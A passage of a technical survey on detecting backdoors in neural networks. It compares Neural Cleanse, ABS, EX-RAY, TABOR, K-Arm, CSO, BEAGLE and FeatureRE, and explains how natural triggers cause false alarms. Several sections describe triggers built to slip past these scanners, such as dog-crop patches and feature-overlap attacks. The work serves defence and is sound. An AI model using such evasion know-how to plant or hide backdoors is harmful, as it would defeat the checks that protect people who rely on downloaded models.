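Natural triggers can make Neural Cleanse flag a clean model. In the ten-label example, suppose nobody has planted a backdoor, and the label that had an injected trigger of norm 15 instead has a natural trigger of norm 45. The median is still 63 and the scaled deviation is still 7.41, so the anomaly index is (63 − 45) / 7.41, or about 2.4. This is above the cut-off of 2, so Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor.

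Neural Cleanse can also flag the wrong label in a model that does have a backdoor. Suppose the ten norms are 45, 50, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 72, where 45 belongs to a natural trigger and 50 to the attacker's. The median and the scaled deviation are again 63 and 7.41. The natural trigger has an index of 2.4 and the injected one 1.75, so Neural Cleanse flags only the clean label. This would count as a success on a benchmark that only tests whether the model is identified as backdoored. A defender who used the reconstructed trigger to repair the model would train it to ignore the wrong pattern, and the attacker's trigger might keep working.

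If the target label has a natural trigger, Neural Cleanse can find that instead of the backdoor. This happened with the yellow rectangle that sent images to "airplane". In 40% of runs, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a wing-like shape instead of the rectangle. In the linear calculation, the optimiser would always select the pixels that add the most points, but in a real network it can get stuck on the wing.

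Running the optimiser several times and keeping the smallest result should help, provided the rectangle is smaller than the wing. If each run had an independent 40% chance of ending on the wing, three runs would all do so only 6.4% of the time. But repeated runs also find smaller natural triggers for the clean labels, so the injected trigger won't necessarily stand out more.

Liu and colleagues also tried data augmentation, adding altered copies of the ten CIFAR-10 images. Neural Cleanse again caught more backdoors but raised more false alarms. With the NiN networks, its detection rate for patches and faint patterns rose from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean models that it passed as clean fell from 85% to 40%. It therefore flagged 60% of clean models, as often as it found the true target in backdoored ones. The researchers suggest that altered copies are too similar to the originals to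 add much variety. A pattern that has to work on only ten images and their near-copies can be small even if it wouldn't work on thousands of others.

### How common are natural triggers?

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in 56 downloaded models. Forty were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. Fourteen were language models and two analysed computer code. The researchers assumed all of them were clean, which is reasonable because the ImageNet models came from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the others came from published repositories.

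One study searched clean models for natural triggers, using 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide. For each attack, it looked for a trigger of the same kind that was no larger than the one attackers had planted. It found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model.

The most striking example is a patch for VGG16, a standard ImageNet network. It covers about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and made the network assign the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The injected patch the paper compares it with covers 4.6%, though it comes from a different ImageNet model. A natural trigger can therefore be about a fifth the size of one an attacker chose.

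The total of 315 includes much more than small patches. Tao and colleagues sorted the image triggers into four classes, according to how an attacker would keep the change from being too obvious:

| What the attack limits | Examples | Average success in 20 clean CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch | 88% |
| | Half of an image from another label | 99.95% |
| Overall size of the pixel changes | Invisible code spread over the image | 96% |
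| | Slight warping of the image | 32% |
| Largest change to any pixel | Faint overlay of another picture | 86% |
| Change in the image's features | Photo filter | 68% |

The second row is a reason to be careful with the total. Pasting half an airplane picture over half a car picture leaves an image that could fairly be called either, and the researchers don't find it surprising that the label changes. By their definition, a trigger shouldn't change what a person sees in the image, and this one arguably does. Warping, however, hardly worked on clean models, which they attribute to the very specific distortions it uses.

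For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the patches matter most. In the 20 CIFAR-10 models, each model's most effective patch succeeded on 76% to 96% of the test images. In 13 of the 20, it succeeded on at least 88%, the cut-off in ABS's released code. By contrast, no clean model scored above 80% in the ABS paper's own tests. Tao and colleagues used a different optimiser and 100 images instead of ten, and their patches may also have had a larger size limit, so the clean models' low scores in the ABS tests could partly reflect a weaker search. Tao and colleagues' results also make the downloaded age model's 88% score less remarkable, although CIFAR-10 networks and age classifiers aren't directly comparable.

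None of the 20 patches reached 99%, the success rate Neural Cleanse normally requires. They would have to be larger, perhaps much larger, to reach it, which may be one reason Neural Cleanse found only 24 natural triggers in the downloaded models. ABS found 53, and a newer patch-based scanner found 65. These are counts of working triggers, and one model can have several, so they don't measure the share of clean models that each scanner would flag.

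A small natural trigger doesn't always cause a false alarm in Neural Cleanse, because the method compares labels within one model. If most of the thousand ImageNet labels had patches of around 0.9%, none of those labels would be an outlier. Neural Cleanse would also miss an injected trigger of 4.6%, because it wouldn't be unusually small compared with the others.

### Why the dataset matters

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the training data. They took eight CIFAR-10 networks of different designs and built triggers that worked on three of them at once. Most of these triggers also worked on more than 70% of images when tested on the other networks. A trigger that exploited a quirk of one network shouldn't transfer like this.

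How a network is trained makes some difference. The researchers retrained one of the networks with different settings and tested the same triggers on it. Training on smaller batches of images cut the success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half of the images or more. The network's design also matters, since triggers built on two networks from one family generally worked better on other networks in that family than on networks outside it.

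This evidence is indirect, because all the networks in the transfer test were trained on the same dataset. A direct test would be to change the images, for example by removing the antlers from most deer, and check whether the trigger disappeared. Still, the antler patterns that ABS found are what one would expect if the data were the main cause.

Training a network to resist ordinary adversarial examples can also protect it against small natural triggers, but with a large loss of accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks trained this way at different strengths. With mild training, natural patches still succeeded on more than 70% of images. With the strongest training, a natural patch had to exceed the size limit, which was based on injected triggers, but the network's ordinary accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normal network. The builders of the TrojAI test models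 also made models resistant to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out. This probably reduced the number of natural triggers without removing them all.

### Is a natural trigger a false positive?

Wang and colleagues argued that the 23 extra labels Neural Cleanse flagged in YouTube Face really were easier to attack. Tao and colleagues go further and define a backdoor vulnerability without regard to the trigger's origin. By their definition, a model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some fixed transformation sends most inputs to the wrong label without changing what a person would see in them. They compare this to a security hole in software, which an intruder can exploit whether a programmer left it deliberately or by accident.

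Other definitions require an attacker. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) treats a backdoor as a second task that an attacker injects into the model alongside its main one. A clean model can't have a backdoor in this sense, so a scanner that reports one because of antlers is wrong. Liu and colleagues take a middle position. They write that calling a strong natural feature a trigger is "partially true", because the feature does redirect other images, but they also want a way to distinguish such features from injected triggers. In *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu later proposed doing this by comparing the features of a suspected trigger with natural features.

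Tao and colleagues have good evidence that natural triggers are a weakness. Anyone who downloads a published model can search it for one using a small number of images. If the model is secret, the transfer results suggest that an attacker could build a trigger on other networks trained on the same data and have a fair chance of success. Some defences also work less well against natural triggers. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with many clean ones and rejects it if the network's predictions hardly vary, because an injected trigger usually keeps working through the blending. When tested against natural patches that worked on images of every label, STRIP let through at least 20% of the stamped images in 17 of 20 ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the natural trigger getting mixed up with the ordinary features of the clean images.

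But a planted backdoor gives the attacker more control. Gu and colleagues could choose a yellow Post-it as their trigger and "speed limit" as the label for stop signs that carried it. An attacker who relies on natural triggers is limited to the patterns and target labels that already work on the network, and the useful patterns may be conspicuous.

The two cases also call for different responses. If a supplier has planted a backdoor, the defender should stop trusting that supplier and get the model elsewhere. Switching suppliers won't help much with a natural trigger, because another network trained on the same dataset will probably have a similar weakness. Retraining can help in both cases. Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated patches for a clean CIFAR-10 network and trained it to resist them. The success rate of the best patch they could find fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell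 from 93.1% to 91.0%.

A defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model has to count a natural trigger as a false positive. Under the broader definition, the correct answer for all 56 downloaded models is "yes", so she learns nothing from it about their suppliers.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

The definition makes a large difference to how useful an alarm is on a public repository. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 models are backdoored, but that the defender's scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. On average it flags 9.5 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is

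$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99} \approx 0.09.$$

About 91% of the alarms are false if only planted backdoors count. If natural triggers caused all 99 alarms on clean models, Tao and colleagues would call every alarm correct.

A false-alarm rate of 10% isn't especially pessimistic, since Neural Cleanse with its original settings flagged 16% of the clean models in two TrojAI rounds. For at least half of the alarms in this example to be real, the rate would have to be below 1%. In a benchmark where half of the models were backdoored, 90% of the alarms would be real even with the 10% false-alarm rate.

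A clean result is more useful on the repository. Of the about 891 models the scanner passes, an average of 0.5 are backdoored. That is about one in 1,800, compared with one in 100 before the scan. The defender could therefore use the scanner to choose among similar models, as long as she didn't treat an alarm as proof of a supplier's guilt.

If she scans the flagged models again with the same method, the second scan will tend to find the same natural triggers, because they are still in the models. If the two scans made mistakes independently instead, only about 10 clean models would fail both, along with 9 backdoored ones, and nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. To remove the false alarms that natural triggers cause, the second scan has to test for something other than a small pattern that works.

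## How can an injected trigger be told from a natural one?

One clean model in the second round of TrojAI had to distinguish two road signs that were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a backdoor in it. ABS found a small patch that looked like the second sign's symbol and made the model mistake the first sign for the second. The patch was similar in size to injected triggers, so its size couldn't be used to tell that the model was clean.

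Changing the size limit doesn't solve this. The polygon triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. *EX-RAY* reports that with a limit of 3,200 pixels, enough for the largest polygons, ABS could flag over 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY keeps ABS's search for a patch but adds a second test, based on the features that the patch changes inside the network. A natural trigger should work by imitating a real difference between two labels, such as the symbol on the sign, whereas an injected trigger should work through something unrelated to the target label, such as a white square. If this is right, these features can be used to tell injected triggers from natural ones even when size can't.

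### Which features does the trigger change?

EX-RAY examines one pair of labels at a time, the label $V$ of the original images and the target label $T$. ABS supplies a patch that makes the model classify images of $V$ as $T$, and EX-RAY tests whether the patch is natural.

It first splits the network at a late inner layer. The part up to that layer, $g$, turns an image into a set of feature maps, which are grids of activations that record where in the image a feature occurs. The rest of the network, $h$, turns the feature maps into a label. EX-RAY then looks for the smallest set of feature maps that accounts for the difference between two images, $x_V$ and $x_T$. It describes this set with a feature mask $M$, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map (unlike the masks in Neural Cleanse and ABS, which have one per pixel). The mask has to satisfy two conditions:

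$$h\big(g(x_V)\cdot M + g(x_T)\cdot(1-M)\big) = V$$

$$h\big(g(x_V)\cdot(1-M) + g(x_T)\cdot M\big) = T$$

In the first line, EX-RAY takes the image of $T$, replaces the selected feature maps with those from the image of $V$, and requires the network to output $V$. The second line is the same exchange in the other direction. A value of 0.5 mixes the two images' feature maps half and half.

Many masks satisfy both conditions. A mask of all ones always does if the network classifies the two images correctly, because that mask exchanges the images entirely. EX-RAY starts with this mask and shrinks it. Whenever the classification loss rises above a threshold, the optimiser gives that loss a very large weight until the exchange works again. Suppose two people's faces differ only in the nose. Exchanging noses and mouths would swap their identities, but exchanging noses alone is enough, so the smallest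 mask leaves the mouth out.

The mask should hold for all the available images of the two labels, and ten images of each would give 100 pairs. EX-RAY saves time by matching them at random into ten pairs. It computes one mask, $M_1$, between clean images of $V$ and clean images of $T$, and another, $M_2$, between images of $V$ and the same images with the patch added. It considers the patch natural if the two masks largely coincide:

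$$\text{sum}\big(\min(M_1,M_2)\big) > \beta\,\min\big(\text{sum}(M_1),\,\text{sum}(M_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the size of the overlap. With the default $\beta$ of 0.8, the overlap has to be more than 80% of the smaller mask.

In the following invented example, $V$ is "truck" and $T$ is "deer". The columns give the mask values for four feature maps. Real feature maps rarely have such a clear meaning.

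| Feature map | Truck and deer ($M_1$) | Truck, with and without an antler patch ($M_2$) | Truck, with and without a white square ($M_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown fur | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overlap with $M_1$ | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The antler patch has an overlap of 1.5 out of 1.5, or 100%, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. The white square has an overlap of 33%, so EX-RAY classifies it as injected and reports a backdoor. If EX-RAY classifies every patch that ABS found in a model as natural, it reports the model as clean.

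The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can turn a truck into a deer either by adding antlers or by suppressing the wheels. A mask that only had to turn trucks into deer might include the antlers but not the wheels, and a natural patch that suppressed the wheels would then seem unrelated to the difference between the labels. This happened in a clean model from the third round, where the one-directional masks had only one entry in common even though the patch resembled the target sign's symbol. The two-directional masks overlapped substantially.

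The two masks can differ even for a natural patch, because the optimisation is partly random and uses few images. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in the other's place. It still counts the patch as natural if $M_1$ works for exchanging plain and stamped images and $M_2$ works for exchanging the two labels, each with over 80% success in both directions.

Comparing activations directly works less well than the exchange test. In the clean octagon model, the stamped images' average activations were further from the target label's than in a backdoored model from the same round (0.74 against 0.59), although a natural trigger should bring them closer. Most of the difference between two sets of activations doesn't affect the label, and the exchange test is meant to find the part that does.

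### How many false alarms does it remove, and at what cost?

Liu and colleagues gave ABS a generous limit on trigger size so that it would miss few backdoors, then used EX-RAY to check the models it flagged. The table covers models with patch triggers.

| Models | Backdoored models caught: ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
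| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

In round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of ABS's false alarms but lost 22% of the backdoors ABS had caught. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common backdoors are. If the round 2 rates applied to the repository with 10 backdoored models out of 1,000, ABS alone would raise about 400 alarms, 9 of them real. Adding EX-RAY would leave about 41 alarms, 7 of them real. The chance that an alarm is real would rise from about 2% to 17%, but the number of backdoored models that pass as clean would rise from about one to three. A defender choosing among many similar models would probably accept this. A defender who has to use a particular model, and would suffer badly from a backdoor, might prefer to investigate all of ABS's alarms.

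EX-RAY also did better than the simpler ways of comparing features. The most accurate of these in round 2 identified the important neurons by blocking parts of the input, and caught 173 backdoored models with 24 false alarms. The adapted version of ABS that Cheng and colleagues tested caught slightly more backdoored models in round 2 than EX-RAY did and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but it used details about the triggers that the competition had announced. An ordinary defender would not have those details, so EX-RAY is more useful to her.

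The test can also be run after other scanners. In round 2, Neural Cleanse detected 180 backdoored models but also flagged 332 of the 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false positives to 73 and the correct detections to 127. Since EX-RAY only reviews triggers that another scanner has found, it can't recover a backdoor that scanner missed.

Liu and colleagues found another difference between injected and natural triggers when they tried to repair five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models by unlearning. Before the repair, the reconstructed triggers had an average size of 19 if injected and 25.8 if natural, too close for size to be a reliable guide. After it, the averages were 97 for injected triggers and 60.2 for natural ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models. A natural trigger seems to be harder to remove because the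 network relies on some of the same features to recognise the label. Ten models are too few to establish a detection rule, but a defender could treat a trigger that survives unlearning as weak evidence that nobody planted it.

### Dropping the requirement that triggers be small

The limit on trigger size can be much higher if a second test removes natural triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) use EX-RAY as that second test in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, and say explicitly that a trigger need not be small or have a fixed pattern. They propose instead that in a backdoored model, features that don't belong to the target class cause the misclassification.

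ABS was tested with and without EX-RAY's test on the composite attack, in which the trigger is a combination of ordinary things. In one face recognition model, adding Barbara Bush to a picture of George H. W. Bush made the network classify it as George W. Bush. The two people can look different in every picture, so there is no fixed patch for the optimiser to recover. With its best size limit, ABS alone detected 71 of 100 models with composite backdoors and wrongly flagged 45 of 100 clean models. With a limit of half the image and EX-RAY's test added, it detected 92 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21 of the clean ones.

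Here the second test reduced false alarms and also increased the number of backdoors caught, because ABS no longer needed a limit that excluded the large natural triggers. The reconstructed patterns still looked like noise, so a person could not have sorted them by eye.

On reflection backdoors, where the trigger is a faint second image like a reflection in glass, the method's accuracy was 80% to 85%, compared with 55% to 68% for ABS alone. These are good results for a method that starts from a patch, but false alarms remain common.

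### When the features mislead the test

EX-RAY assumes that injected triggers and the natural differences between labels use different features. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the trigger was a red polygon, and a strong natural difference between the two labels was that one sign had a red border and the other had a white border. The trigger therefore shared many features with the natural difference, and EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

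EX-RAY made the opposite mistake on a clean model that had two very similar signs among its classes. Even the signs' central symbols looked alike, so a small and fairly arbitrary disturbance was enough to change the label. The disturbance resembled neither sign's distinguishing features, and EX-RAY reported it as injected. The test has no good way of recognising natural triggers that don't look like the target label.

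An attacker can create such an overlap on purpose. Liu and colleagues used parts of a dog picture as triggers for the label "dog" in CIFAR-10 models, and trained ten backdoored models for each trigger size.

| Trigger size in pixels | Success of the same patch on clean models | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 70% | 5 of 10 |

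The false-alarm rate on 20 clean models was 10% throughout. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, since it covers a fifth of the image and already works on 70% of images in clean models. This is a reasonable point about how much the attacker gains, but the backdoor still raises the success rate from 70% to nearly 100%, and EX-RAY misses it half the time.

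Another attack trains the model to push the inner activations of stamped images towards those of the target label, so the trigger itself need not look like anything in that class. At the strongest usable setting, EX-RAY still caught the backdoored model but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones, so being flagged was weak evidence of a backdoor. However, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might make people less willing to use the model.

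### Judging a trigger by its shape

Some methods search for a more plausible trigger from the start. Neural Cleanse penalises a 4 × 4 square and 16 isolated pixels equally for size. A sticker would produce the square, while an optimiser exploiting scattered weaknesses might produce the isolated pixels.

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) penalise scattered and overlarge patterns during the optimisation and introduce a new measure of trigger quality meant to reduce false alarms. They report that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and location vary, and that TABOR typically performs much better. Their method assumes that a real trigger is compact as well as effective, but a natural patch can be compact too. The octagon model's patch was a single small symbol, so a penalty on scattered pixels would hardly affect it.

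TABOR did less well in later tests. Liu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 models with large, complex triggers and chose the cut-off that best separated clean from backdoored models. TABOR detected 3 of 20 composite backdoors and 2 of 20 reflection backdoors, with no false alarms on 20 clean models. The lack of false alarms is not very reassuring, because the cut-off was so strict that TABOR missed most of the backdoors. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024), which presents a rival detector, reports many false alarms for TABOR and attributes them to small natural features that behave like triggers.

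TopoTrigger, described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, makes the preference for compact triggers more precise by penalising masks with many separate pieces. Mask values range from 0 to 1, so the number of pieces depends on the threshold for including a value. TopoTrigger therefore uses persistent homology, a mathematical method that tracks the pieces as this threshold changes.

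Suppose a mask has one peak of 0.9 and another of 0.8, and the highest path between them dips to 0.3. As the threshold falls from 1, the first piece appears at 0.9 and the second at 0.8, and they merge at 0.3. The second piece lasts from 0.8 to 0.3, so its persistence is 0.5. Reducing the persistence means lowering the second peak or filling the gap, and either change makes the mask more connected.

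TopoTrigger also repeats the search with a term that favours patterns unlike those it has already found. This would help with the yellow-rectangle backdoor, because the term would push later rounds away from the wing. In tests, detection got worse when either this term or the topological penalty was removed. But the method assumes that the trigger comes in few pieces. An attacker could avoid detection by using widely separated pixels, and the penalty would not distinguish a sticker from a natural patch that is also in one piece.

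### Comparing labels during the search

K-Arm, by Shen and colleagues, compares the labels while the optimisation is still running and concentrates on the most promising ones, instead of finishing every label's optimisation first. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each label corresponds to one machine, and a few more optimisation steps correspond to one play.

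This assumes that the infected label will look promising before its trigger is complete. If so, K-Arm avoids much of the work on the other labels, as well as the risk of settling on ten neurons at the start, as ABS does. But a label with a strong natural trigger can look promising for the same reason as an infected one. K-Arm still bases its decision on trigger size, so a more efficient search may only find the natural trigger sooner.

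On the CIFAR-10 models with complex triggers, K-Arm caught 3 of 20 composite backdoors and flagged 1 of 20 clean models. On the reflection backdoors, it caught 18 of 20 but flagged 15 clean models. When Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY's test, it caught 16 of 20 backdoors of each kind and flagged 6 and 7 clean models, respectively. K-Arm did better than ABS with EX-RAY in one of three TrojAI rounds and worse in the other two, so the choice of labels matters a lot when triggers are simpler.

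### Suppressing the target label's own features

EX-RAY inspects a trigger's features after the search. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses the features during the search. According to the paper, the optimiser can get images classified as an uninfected label only by using that label's own features, but for an infected label it can also use the trigger. If the optimiser had to avoid a label's own features, it should still be able to do this easily only for the infected label.

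The principle holds exactly in a linear classifier, where each label $k$ has a list of weights $w_k$ and its score for an input $y$ is the dot product $w_k \cdot y$. Some training methods build these weights by adding up multiples of the label's training images. For an infected label, the sum also includes trigger-stamped images from other labels, which add a new direction to the weights.

Suppose the uninfected label "deer" has a weight of 5 in the direction of antlers. The infected label "airplane" has a weight of 3 in the direction of wings and 2 in the direction of the trigger, which is perpendicular to wings. For inputs of length 1, the highest possible scores are 5 for "deer" and $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, or about 3.6, for "airplane", so a detector that looks for the highest score will wrongly flag "deer". If the input must also be perpendicular to every clean image of the label being tested,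 the highest score for "deer" drops to 0, but "airplane" can still reach 2 through the trigger.

Deep networks aren't this tidy, so class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. From about ten clean images per label, it learns which features in a late layer the network needs to recognise that label. It then measures how closely the inner features of a stamped image point in the same direction as these. The measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and CSO counts negative values as 0. The average over the label's clean images is the penalty $C_t$. Added to Neural Cleanse, it gives an objective of the form

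$$\ell\big(t,F(x')\big) + \lambda_1|m| + \lambda_2\,C_t(x').$$

The final test still checks for an unusually small mask, so CSO supplements the size assumption instead of replacing it. An uninfected label should need a larger pattern because CSO penalizes using the antlers or the wing.

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten backdoored models per attack, and scanned each model five times. They used just enough poisoned data to give a high attack success rate, about 90%. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1% of the training images. The table gives the percentage of scans that were correct. A scan of a backdoored model counts as correct only if it also identifies the target label. Both triggers are small patches, 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the blended one is mostly transparent.

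| Dataset | Scanner | Clean models | Opaque patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 82% |
| | with CSO | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 62% | 72% | 54% |
| | with CSO | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 labels | Neural Cleanse | 10% | 100% | 86% |
| | with CSO | 28% | 100% | 100% |

The penalty improved Neural Cleanse's detection of backdoors more than it reduced false alarms on clean models. On TinyImageNet, false alarms fell from 90% of scans to 72%, which still leaves the scanner almost useless as a test for tampering. On CIFAR-10, they hardly changed. With ten models in each group, one model can shift a result by ten points, so the small differences mean little.

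CSO did better when added to a detector that looks for an input with the largest gap between the top two scores, without assuming that the trigger is a patch. With that detector, it reduced false alarms from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues didn't compare CSO with EX-RAY, TABOR or K-Arm, so it isn't clear whether CSO separates natural from injected triggers better than they do.

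CSO fails if the trigger's inner features resemble the target label's own. In a late layer, the similarity was 0.32 for ordinary patches, compared with 0.56 among clean images of the target label. For an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, the figures were 0.63 and 0.73, and Neural Cleanse with CSO detected that attack in only 18% of scans on CIFAR-10. Overlap can't explain every failure. An attack that poisons images without changing their labels had a similarity of only 0.22, yet the detection rate with CSO was 4%. Neural Cleanse alone never detected this attack, and removing the target label's features from the search doesn't help much if the optimiser can't represent the trigger.

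Yang and colleagues also designed a trigger to defeat CSO. They took a 16 × 16 picture of a dog's face, blended random 8 × 8 crops of it into the training images and used "dog" as the target label. Using the detector that looks for the largest gap, CSO found the backdoor in every scan at crop opacities up to 50%, and in 90% of scans at 80% opacity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this result somewhat surprising in *CSO-LLM*, which adapts the method to language models.

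The result doesn't necessarily contradict EX-RAY's failure with dog triggers, because the two tests used different trigger sizes. An 8 × 8 crop covers 64 pixels, and EX-RAY caught every backdoored model when the dog trigger covered 80 pixels. EX-RAY began to fail at 160 pixels. Yang and colleagues tested nothing that large because they considered a 16 × 16 trigger too big for a CIFAR-10 image.

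## What if the trigger is not a patch at all?

Neural Cleanse and ABS both describe a trigger as one mask and one pattern applied identically to every image. A white square fits this description exactly, but a faint picture blended over the whole image, a colour filter or a slight warp fits it badly or not at all. Filters and warps are feature-space triggers, because the same transformation changes the pixels differently in each image.

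### What a mask can't express

Hardly anyone would notice if you raised the brightness of all 1,024 pixels in a plain grey 32 × 32 image by 5 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 2%. But a mask that does this must be above zero at every pixel, so it can't fit into a small area.

Its L1 norm also depends on the image. The mask needed to brighten a pixel is smallest when it blends in pure white. Raising a pixel's brightness by 5 takes a mask value of 5/155, or 0.032, if the pixel starts at 100, and 5/55, or 0.091, if it starts at 200. Over the whole image, those values give norms of 33 and 93. The same barely visible change therefore has about two or six times the norm of the 16-pixel white square, and no single mask produces it on both images.

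A faint blended picture causes the least trouble of the three, because a mask with low values also blends a pattern into the image. The mask's norm overstates how visible the picture is, but the picture is the same on every image, so the optimiser can find it or a smaller substitute. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* that Neural Cleanse found the target label of a blended-picture backdoor in all 50 of their trials.

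Filters are harder to reproduce with a mask and pattern. Suppose the same pixel has a brightness of 100 in one image and 150 in another. A mask value of 0.2 pulls both towards the pattern's colour, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 to 40. Every mask value above zero shrinks the gap. No mask and pattern can reproduce a filter that raises contrast, because such a filter widens the gap.

A warp shifts parts of the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. A pixel in the middle of a clear sky keeps its colour, but one at the edge of a wing may change a lot. Cheng and colleagues show that the changes from one such warp lie along the outlines of objects, which are in different places in every image.

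The size argument holds only if the optimiser can choose the trigger itself, because only then must the smallest pattern be no larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for patches and can't choose a warp, so even a small or invisible warp puts no limit on the size of the patch it will find. On an ImageNet model with a warp trigger, Cheng and colleagues found that the reconstructed patch was too large to distinguish from natural features of the target label.

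### Two photo filters in ABS

Liu and colleagues included two Instagram filters as triggers in their tests of ABS. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast. Gotham makes it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tint. Given the full training set, Neural Cleanse found the target label in only 17% to 33% of runs on models backdoored with these filters, well below its rates for patches and faint patterns on the same networks.

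For filters, ABS replaces the patch with a single layer of arithmetic. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixel and the highest, lowest and average values in a small window around it. The optimiser searches for the weights. For example, a weight of 1.2 on the pixel and −0.2 on the average increases contrast. Where the average is 100, a pixel of 150 becomes 160 and a pixel of 50 becomes 40.

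This version doesn't use a mask, so it has no size budget. Instead, the transformation has to fit into one layer, and the cost function rewards a high structural similarity score (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look on a scale from −1 to 1. The method still searches for compromised neurons and tries to activate one of them, as it does for patches.

The reconstructed filters had a REASR of 90% to 100% in every group of models, with 44 models in total. But Liu and colleagues claim only that ABS handles simple filters. A more complex transformation might not fit into one layer and might violate the assumption that a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. They left such attacks to future work.

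Their caution was justified. Cheng and colleagues assembled 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of several kinds of trigger. The filter version of ABS classified 90% of the models correctly when the trigger was the Instagram filter Nashville, but only 60% when it was another Instagram filter, Toaster. For the warp, it classified 55% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Learning the form from captured images

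ABS needs someone to choose the right form of trigger in advance. BEAGLE, which an earlier section described for patches, infers the form from captured images instead. It alternately refines its estimates of the clean picture and the trigger, because improving one estimate helps improve the other. A generator network trained on ordinary images helps keep the clean picture realistic.

BEAGLE has one formula for patches and another for transformations of the whole image. It groups the captured triggers by their properties, records the range of values each group's formula takes, and builds a scanner that searches within that range. The table gives the share of models each scanner classified correctly.

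| Scanner | Patch, works on all labels | Patch, works on one label | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch version | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter version | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Captured triggers applied directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| Scanner built by BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

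The fourth row comes from applying the recovered triggers to other models without a new search. This works fairly well for filters but poorly for patches and warps, which vary more between backdoored models. The range of values is evidently more useful than the individual triggers.

For filters and warps, BEAGLE does not need to assume that the trigger covers few pixels. Instead, it relies on the next attack resembling one that somebody has already caught. Ten captured images per attack were enough in these tests.

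### Moving the mask inside the network

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues look for a restriction that applies to both patches and transformations and needs no captured images. (This Wang is not the Wang of Neural Cleanse.) Their method, FeatureRE, rests on the assumption that a trigger always sets some of the network's inner activations to roughly the same values, however much the changed pixels vary. When these activations have those values, the network outputs the target label regardless of the other activations.

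Suppose a layer has ten activations and the trigger sets two of them to 6 and 8. All the combinations with those two values form a flat slice through the space of possible activations, which Wang and colleagues call a hyperplane. They plotted the features of six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks, and most images with a trigger lay close to such a slice. They had chosen the vertical axis to represent the neurons most important to the backdoor, so we would expect some separation from clean images. The flatness is better evidence than the separation, because images with very different contents had similar values on that axis.

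FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. As with EX-RAY, call the part before the split $g$ and the part after it $h$. A second network, $G$, transforms the image, and a mask $m$ selects inner activations instead of pixels. For a target label $t$, the optimiser adjusts $G$ and $m$ to minimise

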